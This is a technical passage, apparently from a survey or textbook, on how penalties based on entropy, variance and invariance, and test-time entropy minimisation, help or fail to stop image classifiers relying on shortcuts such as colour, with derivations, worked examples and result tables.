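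The reward might therefore preserve shape in a network that would otherwise represent only colour, but the classifier on top could still use colour alone. Retraining the last layer on pictures with random colours could then make the classifier use shape, as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. Baena and colleagues designed their method for coarse labels rather than shortcuts, so combining the reward with retraining would need its own test.

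## Low-entropy representations when several environments are available

Arpit and colleagues' variance penalty treats the training pictures as one pool, so it can only compare how much the features vary. If the pictures come from several environments, a training method can also compare how well each feature predicts the label in each environment. For example, colour might match the digit in 90% of pictures from one environment and 80% from another, while shape predicts the digit equally well in both. The method can then distinguish colour from shape by this difference, even if colour varies less within a class.

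### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, the principle behind Arpit and colleagues' penalty, weighs what a representation keeps about the picture against what it keeps about the label. It measures both by *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable when another becomes known. For a picture $X$, its representation $Z$ and its label $Y$, it minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \theta\, I(Y;Z)$$

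where $\theta$ sets how much information about the label is worth. In a network without internal randomness, the picture determines the representation, so $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy $H(Z)$. As Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, setting $\theta = 1$ then gives $H(Z) - I(Y;Z) = H(Z\mid Y)$. This is the entropy within each class, which Arpit and colleagues approximate with a variance.

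Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of red 3s and green 7s. A representation of colour and slant holds 1 bit about the label plus the bits that describe the slant, so the information bottleneck discards the slant. A representation of colour alone is ideal by this measure because it holds only the 1 bit about the label. On pooled data, the information bottleneck therefore favours the shortcut, which is consistent with the failure of the variational information bottleneck on two-colour MNIST.

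### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cow and pasture is strong but varies, whereas the animal's shape identifies it in both countries. Shuffling the two sets together destroys the information about which links vary between countries. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) keeps the sets separate to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

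In a simple regression example, a cause $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $x_2$ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table gives the least-squares weights.

| Inputs used | Weights at $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
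| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Because $x_2$ measures the label with less noise, inverse-variance weighting gives it 10 or 20 times the weight of $x_1$. But only the regression on $x_1$ has the same weight in both environments, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) selects it, even though it is less accurate on the training data.

Searching for such a representation directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the network's output $f$ by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalise any environment in which changing $w$ would reduce the loss $R^e$:

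$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Whether the condition excludes colour depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the optimal log-odds are 2.20 when colour is right 90% of the time and 1.39 when it is right 80% of the time, so no single value is optimal in both environments. If the loss only counts errors, "red means 3" is the best colour rule in both environments, so the condition does not exclude it.

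The test case in 2019 was environment-coloured MNIST, in which digits 0 to 4 form one class, digits 5 to 9 form the other, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The colour follows the label after flipping rather than the digit, so it carries information about the label that the digit lacks. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues reran the test for *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). Ordinary training reached 16.8% accuracy in the test environment, IRM reached 67.0%, and a network trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the label reached 70.4%.

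Like the original experiment, this rerun tuned the settings on pictures from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned them on the training environments instead, ordinary training reached 17.2% and IRM 16.5%. Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so this kind of tuning selects settings that lead the model to rely on it. IRM's penalty is also only an approximation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the penalty fails most clearly in a version of the task where colour is the reliable feature.

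### When the digit determines the label

In most labelled image datasets, people choose the label by looking at the object, so colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Ahuja and colleagues call such intended features *fully informative*. In environment-coloured MNIST, the shape is only *partially informative*.

IRM has little effect when the intended feature is fully informative. Suppose shape and colour are each +1 or −1, the label equals shape, and colour agrees with it in 90% of pictures. Any classifier that gives shape more weight than colour makes no errors in either environment, so all of these classifiers satisfy IRM's condition when the loss is the number of errors. A classifier with weights of 1 for shape and 0.5 for colour is correct as long as colour is ±1, but it misclassifies a test picture with shape +1 and colour −3, because the score is 1 − 1.5 =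 −0.5.

Whether test values stay within the range of the training values is a question of *support overlap*. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classifiers whose intended feature is fully informative and leaves a gap between the classes:

- If the intended feature can take new values in testing, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error, because several boundaries fit into the gap and the training data cannot show which is right.
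- If every test combination of shape and colour also occurs in training, both ordinary training and IRM succeed.
- If only the values of the intended feature are certain to recur, both can fail.

If all training 3s are red, a green 3 violates the second condition, even though green ink and the shape of a 3 both appear in the training data. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that the first condition is stricter than necessary. New shapes do no harm if every classifier that is optimal for the training shapes is also optimal for the test shapes.

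For the third case, Ahuja and colleagues add an entropy penalty. In the example with ±1 features, a representation of both features has an entropy of 1.02 nats, and one of either feature alone has 0.69. Shape alone has the least entropy among representations that allow error-free classification. Colour alone has the same entropy as shape and is excluded only because it is wrong in 10% of pictures.

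The general theorem assumes that the shortcut is a linear function of the intended features plus bounded, zero-mean noise. Suppose a classifier gives colour some weight and still classifies as well as possible. Its output then has a part that depends on shape and a part that is colour noise. The predictions are right whether the noise is positive or negative, so they remain right without it. Adding independent noise always raises entropy, so the solution with the least entropy gives colour no weight.

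This argument fails when the intended feature is only partially informative. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label indicates, with random errors, whether two random bits differ, and the shortcut is a single bit that predicts the label more accurately. The two intended bits have an entropy of 1.39 nats and the shortcut 0.69, so the bottleneck selects the shortcut. IRM can exclude the shortcut if the shortcut's accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend using both penalties when nobody knows which case applies.

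### From entropy to variance, again

Ahuja and colleagues add $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$ to the IRM objective above, replacing the entropy with a variance as Arpit and colleagues do. $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance over all pictures, whereas Arpit and colleagues penalise the variance within each class.

For a linear model trained with squared error on pooled data, this change removes the penalty's effect. If the features average zero, the best weights are $C^{-1}b/(1+\beta)$, the unpenalised weights divided by $1+\beta$, so every picture keeps its predicted class. The penalty can matter with other losses. At the output layer it acts much like the squared penalty of Puli and colleagues, as clean logit pairing did. It should therefore work by controlling the margins, and it should need training pictures that break the shortcut.

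A theorem about training speed is consistent with this reading. In the example with ±1 features, gradient descent on an exponential loss eventually removes the model's reliance on colour, but very slowly. By the time training with a penalty of strength 0.58 has reduced the weight of colour to 0.1% of the weight of shape, the ratio is still at least 9% in training without the penalty.

The experiments used four image datasets. Ten-class coloured MNIST adapts a two-class task from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). Each digit has its own colour in all pictures from one training environment and in about 90% of those from the other, and the test colours are random. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with one location reserved for testing. The COCO task uses objects on coloured backgrounds, and the backgrounds change in the test. The table gives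 test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With entropy penalty | IRM | IRM with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class coloured MNIST | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Environment-coloured MNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The first row supports the theory best. The digit is fully informative there, and the entropy penalty gains 11 points while IRM gains one. The penalty's gain remains when the settings are tuned on the training environments alone. But a network trained on random colours reached 99.0%, so the penalty closed less than a third of the gap. About 1,800 of the 40,000 training pictures had the wrong colour for their digit, and training with the penalty could use these exceptions.

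The 50.2% in the second row is about what chance would give, because the task has two classes of roughly equal size. Tuning on the test environment would therefore select a network that has learned nothing over one that follows colour and is right 17% of the time.

On both versions of MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues found the penalty much more effective on the last hidden layer than on the output. Arpit and colleagues had no success with a late layer, but their training pictures contained no exceptions.

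### Entropy within each class

Nguyen and colleagues penalise $H(Z\mid Y)$ instead of $H(Z)$. They first use IRM to extract the features whose link to the label is the same in all training environments. Some of these may still be shortcuts that fail in a new environment, and the entropy penalty is supposed to remove them. Their theorem makes three assumptions about the intended feature $Z_i$ and the shortcut $Z_s$:

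- Within a class, the two are independent.
- The intended feature has the lower entropy within a class, $H(Z_i\mid Y) < H(Z_s\mid Y)$.
- The representation is a weighted sum $aZ_i + bZ_s$, and all three quantities have a within-class variance of 1.

The first and third assumptions imply $a^2+b^2=1$. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

$$H(Z\mid Y) \ge H(Z_i\mid Y) + b^2\left[H(Z_s\mid Y) - H(Z_i\mid Y)\right]$$

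The bracket is positive by the second assumption, so the entropy is lowest when $b=0$ and the shortcut is gone.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the second assumption by saying that the intended feature should be the more accurate predictor, since otherwise every method of this kind would fail. Neither part of this justification holds in general. Low entropy does not imply accuracy, because a border that is black in every picture has no entropy within a class but gives no information about the label. Nor does every method fail when the intended feature is less accurate, since IRM reached 67% on environment-coloured MNIST, where colour is the better predictor.

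The third assumption also makes the theorem different from any penalty on variance. If all variances are 1, the features can differ in entropy only through the form of their distributions. A Gaussian feature has an entropy of 1.42 nats and a uniformly distributed one 1.24, so a uniform shape score would have lower entropy than a colour with Gaussian jitter, however little the colour varied before rescaling. A colour with no jitter cannot be rescaled to a variance of 1, so the theorem does not apply to it.

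### A colour that is right in every environment

Deng and Jia construct a case in which the entropy argument leads to the shortcut. Shape takes six values with equal probability, and its sign determines the label. Colour takes one value per class in each training environment, and this pairing reverses at test time. The table assumes no label noise.

| Feature | Values in training | Entropy in one environment | Entropy within a class | Training error | Test error |
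|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −4, −3, −2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Colour | ±1, or ±0.5 in the second environment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |

A classifier based on colour is optimal in both environments, so it satisfies the invariance condition of Ahuja and colleagues. It also has the lower entropy, so IRM with an entropy penalty selects colour and misclassifies every test picture. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a similar rule, choosing the invariant feature with the least information about the input, which would also select colour here.

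The two theorems exclude this case through different assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the shortcut is a linear function of shape plus noise, but this colour depends only on the sign of shape and has no noise. Nguyen and colleagues assume directly that the shortcut has the higher entropy within a class.

Penalising variance instead of entropy still favours colour over shape, whether the penalty is on total or within-class variance. In the first table of features, colour has the larger total variance, at 0.65 compared with 0.29 for shape, but a classifier can rescale its inputs, so the fair comparison is between outputs with the same class averages. If those averages are ±1, for example, the total variance is 1.02 for colour and 1.16 for shape.

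Having several environments helps when the colour's accuracy differs between them. In environment-coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only the colour fits the pooled data with log-odds of 1.73. Its derivative in the IRM penalty is $1.73\times(0.85-p)$, where $p$ is the colour's accuracy in that environment. This is about −0.087 at 90% and +0.087 at 80%, so the squared derivative is 0.0075 in both. A classifier that uses only the digit has a derivative of zero in both environments, but its cross-entropy is 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the colour classifier. The digit classifier has the lower total loss when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

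If the accuracies were 86% and 84%, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 460. If they were equal, no value of $\lambda$ would be large enough. This comparison does not involve the entropy of either feature, so it can reject a colour that every entropy penalty would keep.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on digits with two colours per label. One experiment used four environments, each with a fixed colour per label. Another used two environments that mixed each label's colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either experiment, probably because each label kept its own colours. A colour therefore always indicated the same label, even though its frequency varied between environments.

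Environments that each contain a single class do not help either. In another of Deng and Jia's examples, the shortcut has one constant value in the first environment, where all labels are 0, and a different constant value in the second, where all labels are 1. This could happen if one camera took all the pictures of cows and another took all the pictures of camels. The shortcut identifies the class perfectly in training and has zero entropy within each environment, but a classifier that uses it is wrong on half of the test examples. Deng and Jia's remedy adds counterfactual information about cases missing from the training data, and can work with a single environment.

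### How strong the penalty must be

Even when the environments differ, a penalty may only weaken the shortcut, or may remove the intended feature too. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) use the mathematical form of the penalty near zero to predict which will happen. Their method comes from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how magnetism appears or vanishes at a critical temperature.

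Their basic model has one feature and two layers, with weights $w$ and $\theta$, so the feature's influence on the output is $w\theta$. Let $a$ be the average product of feature and label, $m$ the feature's mean square, $\mu$ the weight decay and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the feature differs between environments. A quadratic penalty adds $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$ to the loss and a quartic one adds $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma w^2\theta^2$. After training, the influence is

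$$|w\theta| = \frac{\left[\,|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\right]_+}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

where $[\;]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The next table uses $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, which are values from one of the paper's experiments.

| Penalty strength | Influence, quadratic penalty | Influence, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
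| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The two penalties have different effects when both weights are small. The gain from using the feature is proportional to $w\theta$, which is quadratic in the weights, so a strong enough quadratic penalty outweighs it and the weights stay at zero. Near zero, a quartic penalty is negligible compared with this gain, so the feature always has some influence.

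Penalties that match the average representation across environments are quadratic. V-REx, which penalises differences between the environments' losses, is quartic when the losses are equal at the start. Fishr, which matches the variances of gradients, is too. The IRM penalty is also quartic near zero, but it has higher-order terms with opposite signs, and its effect can change direction as the penalty grows.

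For a feature with influence $s = w\theta$, the IRM penalty under squared error is the average of $(c_e s - q_e s^2)^2$ over environments, where $c_e$ is the feature's average product with the label in environment $e$ and $q_e$ is its mean square. A stable feature can avoid the penalty at $s = c_e/q_e$, which is the same in every environment. But when $s$ is close to zero, each environment's term is about $c_e^2s^2$, so the penalty is as large for a stable feature as for an equally predictive shortcut. The leading term of V-REx depends on the variance of $c_e$ between environments, so it does not penalise the stable feature.

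### Damage to the intended feature

A quadratic penalty removes a feature at the strength $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$. No strength removes the intended feature if its $\gamma$ is zero, but in a finite sample the feature's average differs between environments by chance, which makes $\gamma$ positive. With 256 examples per environment, Wang and colleagues measured an average $\gamma$ of 0.029 for the intended feature and 5.1 for the shortcut. With 8,192 examples, $\gamma$ for the intended feature fell to 0.0005. By the formula, the smaller samples lose the shortcut at a strength of about 0.6 and the intended feature at about 56. With the larger samples, the intended feature disappears at about 3,000.

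A penalty can also destroy information that two features carry jointly. In another experiment, one feature was the signal plus a background that changed between environments, and the other contained the same background with the opposite sign, so their sum was stable. Penalizing each feature separately removed both. A penalty that accounted for their relationship kept the sum, but it required knowing the true relationship, which a few training environments cannot determine without further assumptions.

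Wang and colleagues then tested images of low and high digits, with a quarter of the labels flipped and a bright marker in the corner as the shortcut. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is chance. "Marker response" is how much the output changes when the marker appears, relative to the change under ordinary training.

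| Digits in the four environments | Method | Marker response | AUC for the true digit class | AUC with the marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Identical | Matching averages | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Identical | V-REx | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Different | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Different | V-REx | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Different | Fishr, weaker | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
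| Different | Fishr, stronger | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Several methods removed the marker and kept the digit when the environments contained identical digits. But this requires copies of each picture that differ only in the shortcut, and someone who can make such copies could randomise the marker instead. The methods did much worse when the digits differed, although Wang and colleagues had matched the digits closely. Each environment also had only a quarter as many pictures in that case, so the worse results could be due to the smaller sample, the remaining differences between digits, or both.

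Chance differences are a particular problem when a single colour is right in every environment. If each environment has equal numbers of 3s and 7s and the same two inks, the average colour hardly varies between environments, while the average shape depends on who wrote the digits. The chance value of $\gamma$ is proportional to within-class variance, which is 0.01 for colour and 0.04 for shape in the first table of features. With a weight decay of 0.2, removing colour takes a penalty about 11 times as strong as removing shape.

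## Penalties on the entropy of predictions

Comparing environments requires labelled pictures from each one. The entropy of a prediction doesn't depend on the true label, so a network can minimise it on unlabelled pictures, including new ones whose colours no longer match the digits. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation in 2004 for datasets with few labels. In the methods below, a network first learns from labelled pictures and then trains further to become more confident on unlabelled ones. These methods assume that confident predictions are more often right and can therefore replace labels.

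### What one step does to colour

Suppose a network has two classes and a single output $z$, the *logit*, so that class +1 has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = \log\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -z\,p(1-p)$$

A descent step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the logit by $\eta z p(1-p)$, so positive logits rise and negative ones fall, whether or not the prediction is right. The change is zero at $z=0$, largest at $|z| = 1.54$ (a probability of 0.82 for the favoured class), and small again for very confident predictions. Lee's pseudo-labels push the logit in the same direction, but most strongly when the network is least certain.

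In a linear model $z = w_c c + w_s s$, let the colour $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for green, and the shape $s$ be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. Each step adds $\eta z p(1-p)$ times the feature to that feature's weight.

If the weights are 2 for colour and 1 for shape, a green 3 has a logit of −1, so the model classifies it as a 7 with 73% confidence. The factor $zp(1-p)$ is −0.20. With $\eta = 1$, colour's weight rises by 0.20 because $c$ is also negative, and shape's weight falls by 0.20. The model then classifies the same picture as a 7 with 80% confidence. On a red 3, where colour and shape agree, both weights rise by 0.14. The table gives these changes for three sets of starting weights, along with the average change over test pictures, half of which have the wrong colour. The changes are the same for 7s.

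| Starting weights, colour and shape | Change from a red 3 | Change from a green 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | +0.14 and +0.14 | +0.20 and −0.20 | +0.17 and −0.03 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.14 and +0.14 | −0.20 and +0.20 | −0.03 and +0.17 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | +0.18 and +0.18 | −0.07 and +0.07 | +0.06 and +0.13 |

In the first row, the model relies mostly on colour, and the weight on colour grows. In the second, it relies mostly on shape, and the weight on colour shrinks. The third row has the same ratio of weights as the second, but the weight on colour still grows, because a model with uncertain predictions can lower their entropy by increasing the weight on any feature.

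If every test colour is reversed, only the green-3 column applies. A model that starts with weights of 2 and 1 is then wrong on every picture, and each step makes it more confident.

### Adapting a network while it is in use

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced entropy minimisation for *fully test-time adaptation*, in which the network adapts using only its own parameters and the unlabelled test pictures. For a single picture, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Tent therefore works on batches and changes less than 1% of the parameters.

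These parameters belong to the normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent recalculates the means and standard deviations on the test pictures and adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent on the entropy. It makes each gradient update after predicting, so only later batches benefit.

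Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog. Recalculating only the means and standard deviations gave 49.9%. One pass of Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0% for a network trained on house numbers and tested on MNIST, but raised it from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on MNIST and tested on house numbers. Most of the second network's starting predictions were wrong, so most of the updates reinforced mistakes.

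A network that has learned a colour shortcut can be in the same position. Recalculating the normalisation averages, which is the first half of Tent, left Arpit and colleagues' network near chance accuracy on two-colour MNIST. Minimising entropy from there would reinforce predictions that are wrong about nine times out of ten. Also, changing the scales and shifts can weaken the colour signal only to the extent that colour and shape occupy different channels.

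### When entropy minimisation removes a shortcut

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that the process in the second row of the table can continue until the classifier no longer uses the shortcut. They study a linear classifier trained on labelled data in which the shortcut predicts the label. In the unlabelled data, the shortcut is Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of both the label and the intended features.

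The analysis replaces the entropy with $e^{-|z|}$, which is easier to work with and, like the entropy, shrinks exponentially as confidence grows. With this loss, minimising entropy gives exactly the same updates as pseudo-labelling if the labels are renewed after every step. The weights are also rescaled to length 1 after each step, since otherwise the classifier could lower the loss by enlarging all its weights.

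The shortcut can disappear because the noise it adds to the logit raises the average loss on pictures with a clear shape. Suppose the logit is the sum of a part $\mu$ from the intended features and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ from the shortcut. For a picture with a clear shape, say $\mu = 3$, the average loss is 0.050 without the shortcut and 0.081 with $\sigma = 1$. The loss curve is convex there, so a drop in confidence raises the loss more than an equal rise in confidence lowers it. For a picture with no usable shape, $\mu = 0$, the same noise cuts the average loss from 1 to 0.52, because any movement away from zero counts as confidence. The shortcut loses weight if the clear pictures influence the gradient more than the unclear ones.

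Chen and colleagues give two examples in which minimising the loss increases reliance on the shortcut. In the first, the starting classifier ignores the intended feature, so $\mu$ is zero everywhere. In the second, most predictions are extremely confident and a few are unconfident. Suppose $\mu = 10$ for 99% of the pictures and 0 for the rest. Raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 adds only 0.00003 to the loss of a confident picture but reduces the loss of an unconfident one by 0.48. The average loss falls from 0.0100 to 0.0053, so minimising it increases reliance on the shortcut, even though the classifier was right about almost every picture at the start.

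The main theorem excludes both cases through conditions on the data and the starting classifier:

- The intended features form clusters that have a single peak along every direction and are neither too wide nor too narrow. This provides a continuum between confident and unconfident predictions.
- Some classifier that ignores the shortcut has a loss of at most $\tau\kappa$ on the unlabelled data, where $\tau$ is the share of the smallest cluster and $\kappa$ depends on the clusters' form. This means that the clusters lie far enough from the decision boundary.
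- The starting classifier also has a loss of at most $\tau\kappa$. Its weights on the intended features have a length of at least one half, and the shortcut's contribution has a variance $\sigma^2$ below a small constant, for which 0.03 is a possible value, or less for some cluster forms.

The length of the shortcut's weights then falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. If the intended feature is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class, a sufficiently accurate starting classifier converges to the best possible one.

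These conditions are hard to meet for a classifier trained on one colour per class. In the worked example, colour had 25 times the weight of shape, so after rescaling the weight vector to length 1, shape has a weight of 0.04, far below one half.

The theorem's shortcut is also Gaussian, whereas colour forms two tight clusters if the test digits are still pure red or pure green, but now at random. Let colour and shape again be centred on ±1 with variances of 0.01 and 0.25. The loss, which is the average of $e^{-|z|}$, is 0.37 for a classifier that uses only colour and 0.41 for one that uses only shape. Colour has the lower loss because its clusters are tighter, even though the colour classifier is right only half of the time. Both classifiers are local minima, and an equal mixture of the two features has a loss of 0.51, so the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches.

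The experiments also show that the starting point matters. Chen and colleagues first trained networks on labelled pictures with a shortcut, then minimised entropy on unlabelled pictures without it. In their CelebA task, unlike in the earlier one, gender is the label and hair colour is the shortcut.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour always matches gender in training | 81% | 88% |
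| Ten digits, colour matches in 95% of training pictures | 82% | 91% |
| Low or high digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour matches in 97% of training pictures | 72% | 67% |

In the two ten-digit tasks, a small change in the strength of the shortcut turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. For low and high digits, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the network had changed as the theory predicts. They compared the outputs for each of 10,000 test digits across different colours. In 9,251 cases, the average output had moved further from zero without changing sign, and the outputs varied less with colour. Self-training corrected 349 mistakes and introduced 86 new ones.

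### Confident predictions based on the background

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examines adaptation methods that rely on the most confident predictions. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps highlighted mainly the bird when a confident prediction was correct, but relatively more of the background when it was wrong.

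The paper calls a picture *harmful* if an update on it reduces the gap between the average logits of the two classes. For a linear classifier with features $v(x)$ and predicted class $\hat y = \pm 1$, this happens when

$$\hat y\, v(x)\cdot\left(\mathbb{E}[v\mid y=+1]-\mathbb{E}[v\mid y=-1]\right) < 0$$

where the averages are over the test data. The condition follows from the entropy gradient, since each update moves the weights in the direction $\hat y\, v(x)$. Even a correct prediction can be harmful. Suppose colour is ±3, shape is ±1, and 80% of the test pictures have the wrong colour. The difference between the class averages is then −3.6 for colour and 2 for shape. For a red 3 that the model correctly calls a 3, the expression is $3\times(-3.6)+1\times 2 = -8.8$. The update strengthens colour, which misleads the model on most of the other pictures.

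The proposed method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), adds a test of whether a prediction depends on shape. It cuts the picture into a grid of patches, usually 4 × 4, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\mathrm{PLPD} = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Shuffling a picture of a red 3 destroys the shape of the digit but keeps its colour. If the network still predicts a 3 with the same probability, the pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD) is zero and DeYO skips the picture. DeYO updates the network only on pictures with low entropy and a PLPD above a threshold, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and higher PLPD. Thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3 work best. The check requires one extra prediction per picture.

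The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent. EATA is an earlier method that selects pictures by their entropy.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, average | Coloured MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

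On Waterbirds, Tent hardly changed the average but cost the worst group almost 11 points. A designer without group labels would probably not notice. The starting network was right on 83% of the pictures, but that alone doesn't satisfy Chen and colleagues' conditions, which also limit how much the starting classifier may use the shortcut. DeYO improved both figures on both datasets. (The text puts its average lead over the second-best method at 17.43 points on the digits and 4.47 on Waterbirds, but the paper's own results give 14.47 and 1.65.)

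PLPD also helped distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones on ImageNet-C, where shortcuts are weaker, even among pictures with low entropy. Among noisy pictures with low entropy, the unadapted network was right on 49.1% of those with high PLPD and 33.5% of the others. On Waterbirds, selecting pictures by PLPD alone worked better than using both criteria.

DeYO relies on the designer knowing that shape is the intended feature. If colour were intended and shape the shortcut, DeYO would select the wrong pictures. It could also select the wrong pictures if the shortcut depends on position, as a marker in one corner does, because shuffling the patches moves the marker and may lower the network's confidence.

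### Equally confident solutions that disagree

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, trace the problem to a symmetry of the entropy. Their lemma is that for every logit $z$,

$$H(\sigma(z)) = H(\sigma(-z))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reversing the sign of the logit exchanges $p$ and $1-p$, which leaves the entropy unchanged. With more than two classes, the entropy stays the same if the probabilities are assigned to the classes in a different order.

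Two classifiers can therefore both have almost zero entropy and still disagree on any subset of the pictures. If one uses only colour and the other only shape, and both always have logits of ±5, each has an entropy of 0.04 nats, but they disagree on every green 3 and every red 7. The classifiers' error rates are equal if each is right on half of the pictures on which they disagree, so Shamsi and colleagues are not quite right to claim that the rates must differ unless all those pictures have the same true label.

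To see whether this happens in practice, they ran DeYO five times on blurred ImageNet pictures, updating the model on one picture at a time and changing only the random seed between runs. The final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was the fourth most accurate. This shows that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy, but because blur is not a shortcut, it doesn't show that the less accurate runs relied on one.

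The proposed remedy adapts three copies of the normalisation parameters and combines their predictions. The loss is the average entropy-based loss of the copies plus a term that keeps them different. Shamsi and colleagues tried several such terms:

- one that rewards differences between the copies' output probabilities;
- *Stein variational gradient descent*, which pushes the copies' parameters apart while a penalty keeps them near the original network;
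- one that penalises copies whose entropy responds in the same way to changes in the pixels. (The published formula has the wrong sign and would reward this.)

They also tried using a different optimiser for each copy and adding flipped versions of the pictures. The next table gives average accuracy on the two shortcut datasets.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 56.3% | 81.9% |
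| DeYO | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Three copies, no diversity term | 79.2% | 87.9% |
| Three copies, output diversity | 80.2% | 88.5% |
| Three copies, Stein method | 80.4% | 88.3% |
| Three copies, pixel-gradient diversity | 81.3% | 89.2% |

About half of the gain over DeYO came from having three copies, and the rest from making them different. The method needs roughly three times the computation at test time. Shamsi and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy for these datasets, so it may have fallen despite the gains, as it did with Tent on Waterbirds.

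Diversity alone cannot identify the copy that uses shape. If two copies follow colour and one follows shape, the combined prediction may still follow colour. The method keeps DeYO's shape test for selecting pictures. On the coloured digits, DeYO improves on Tent by more than four times as much as the diverse copies improve on DeYO.

### Rewarding entropy instead

The confidence penalty has the opposite sign. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract $\beta$ times the entropy of the prediction from the cross-entropy during ordinary training with labels. For two classes, let $z$ be the logit of the correct class and $p$ its probability. Then

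$$\frac{d}{dz}\left(-\log p-\beta H\right) = -(1-p)+\beta z p(1-p) = (1-p)(\beta z p-1)$$

Without the penalty, this derivative is always negative, so training keeps raising the logit. With the penalty, training raises or lowers the logit until $zp = 1/\beta$.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Logit at which training stops | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
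| 1 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
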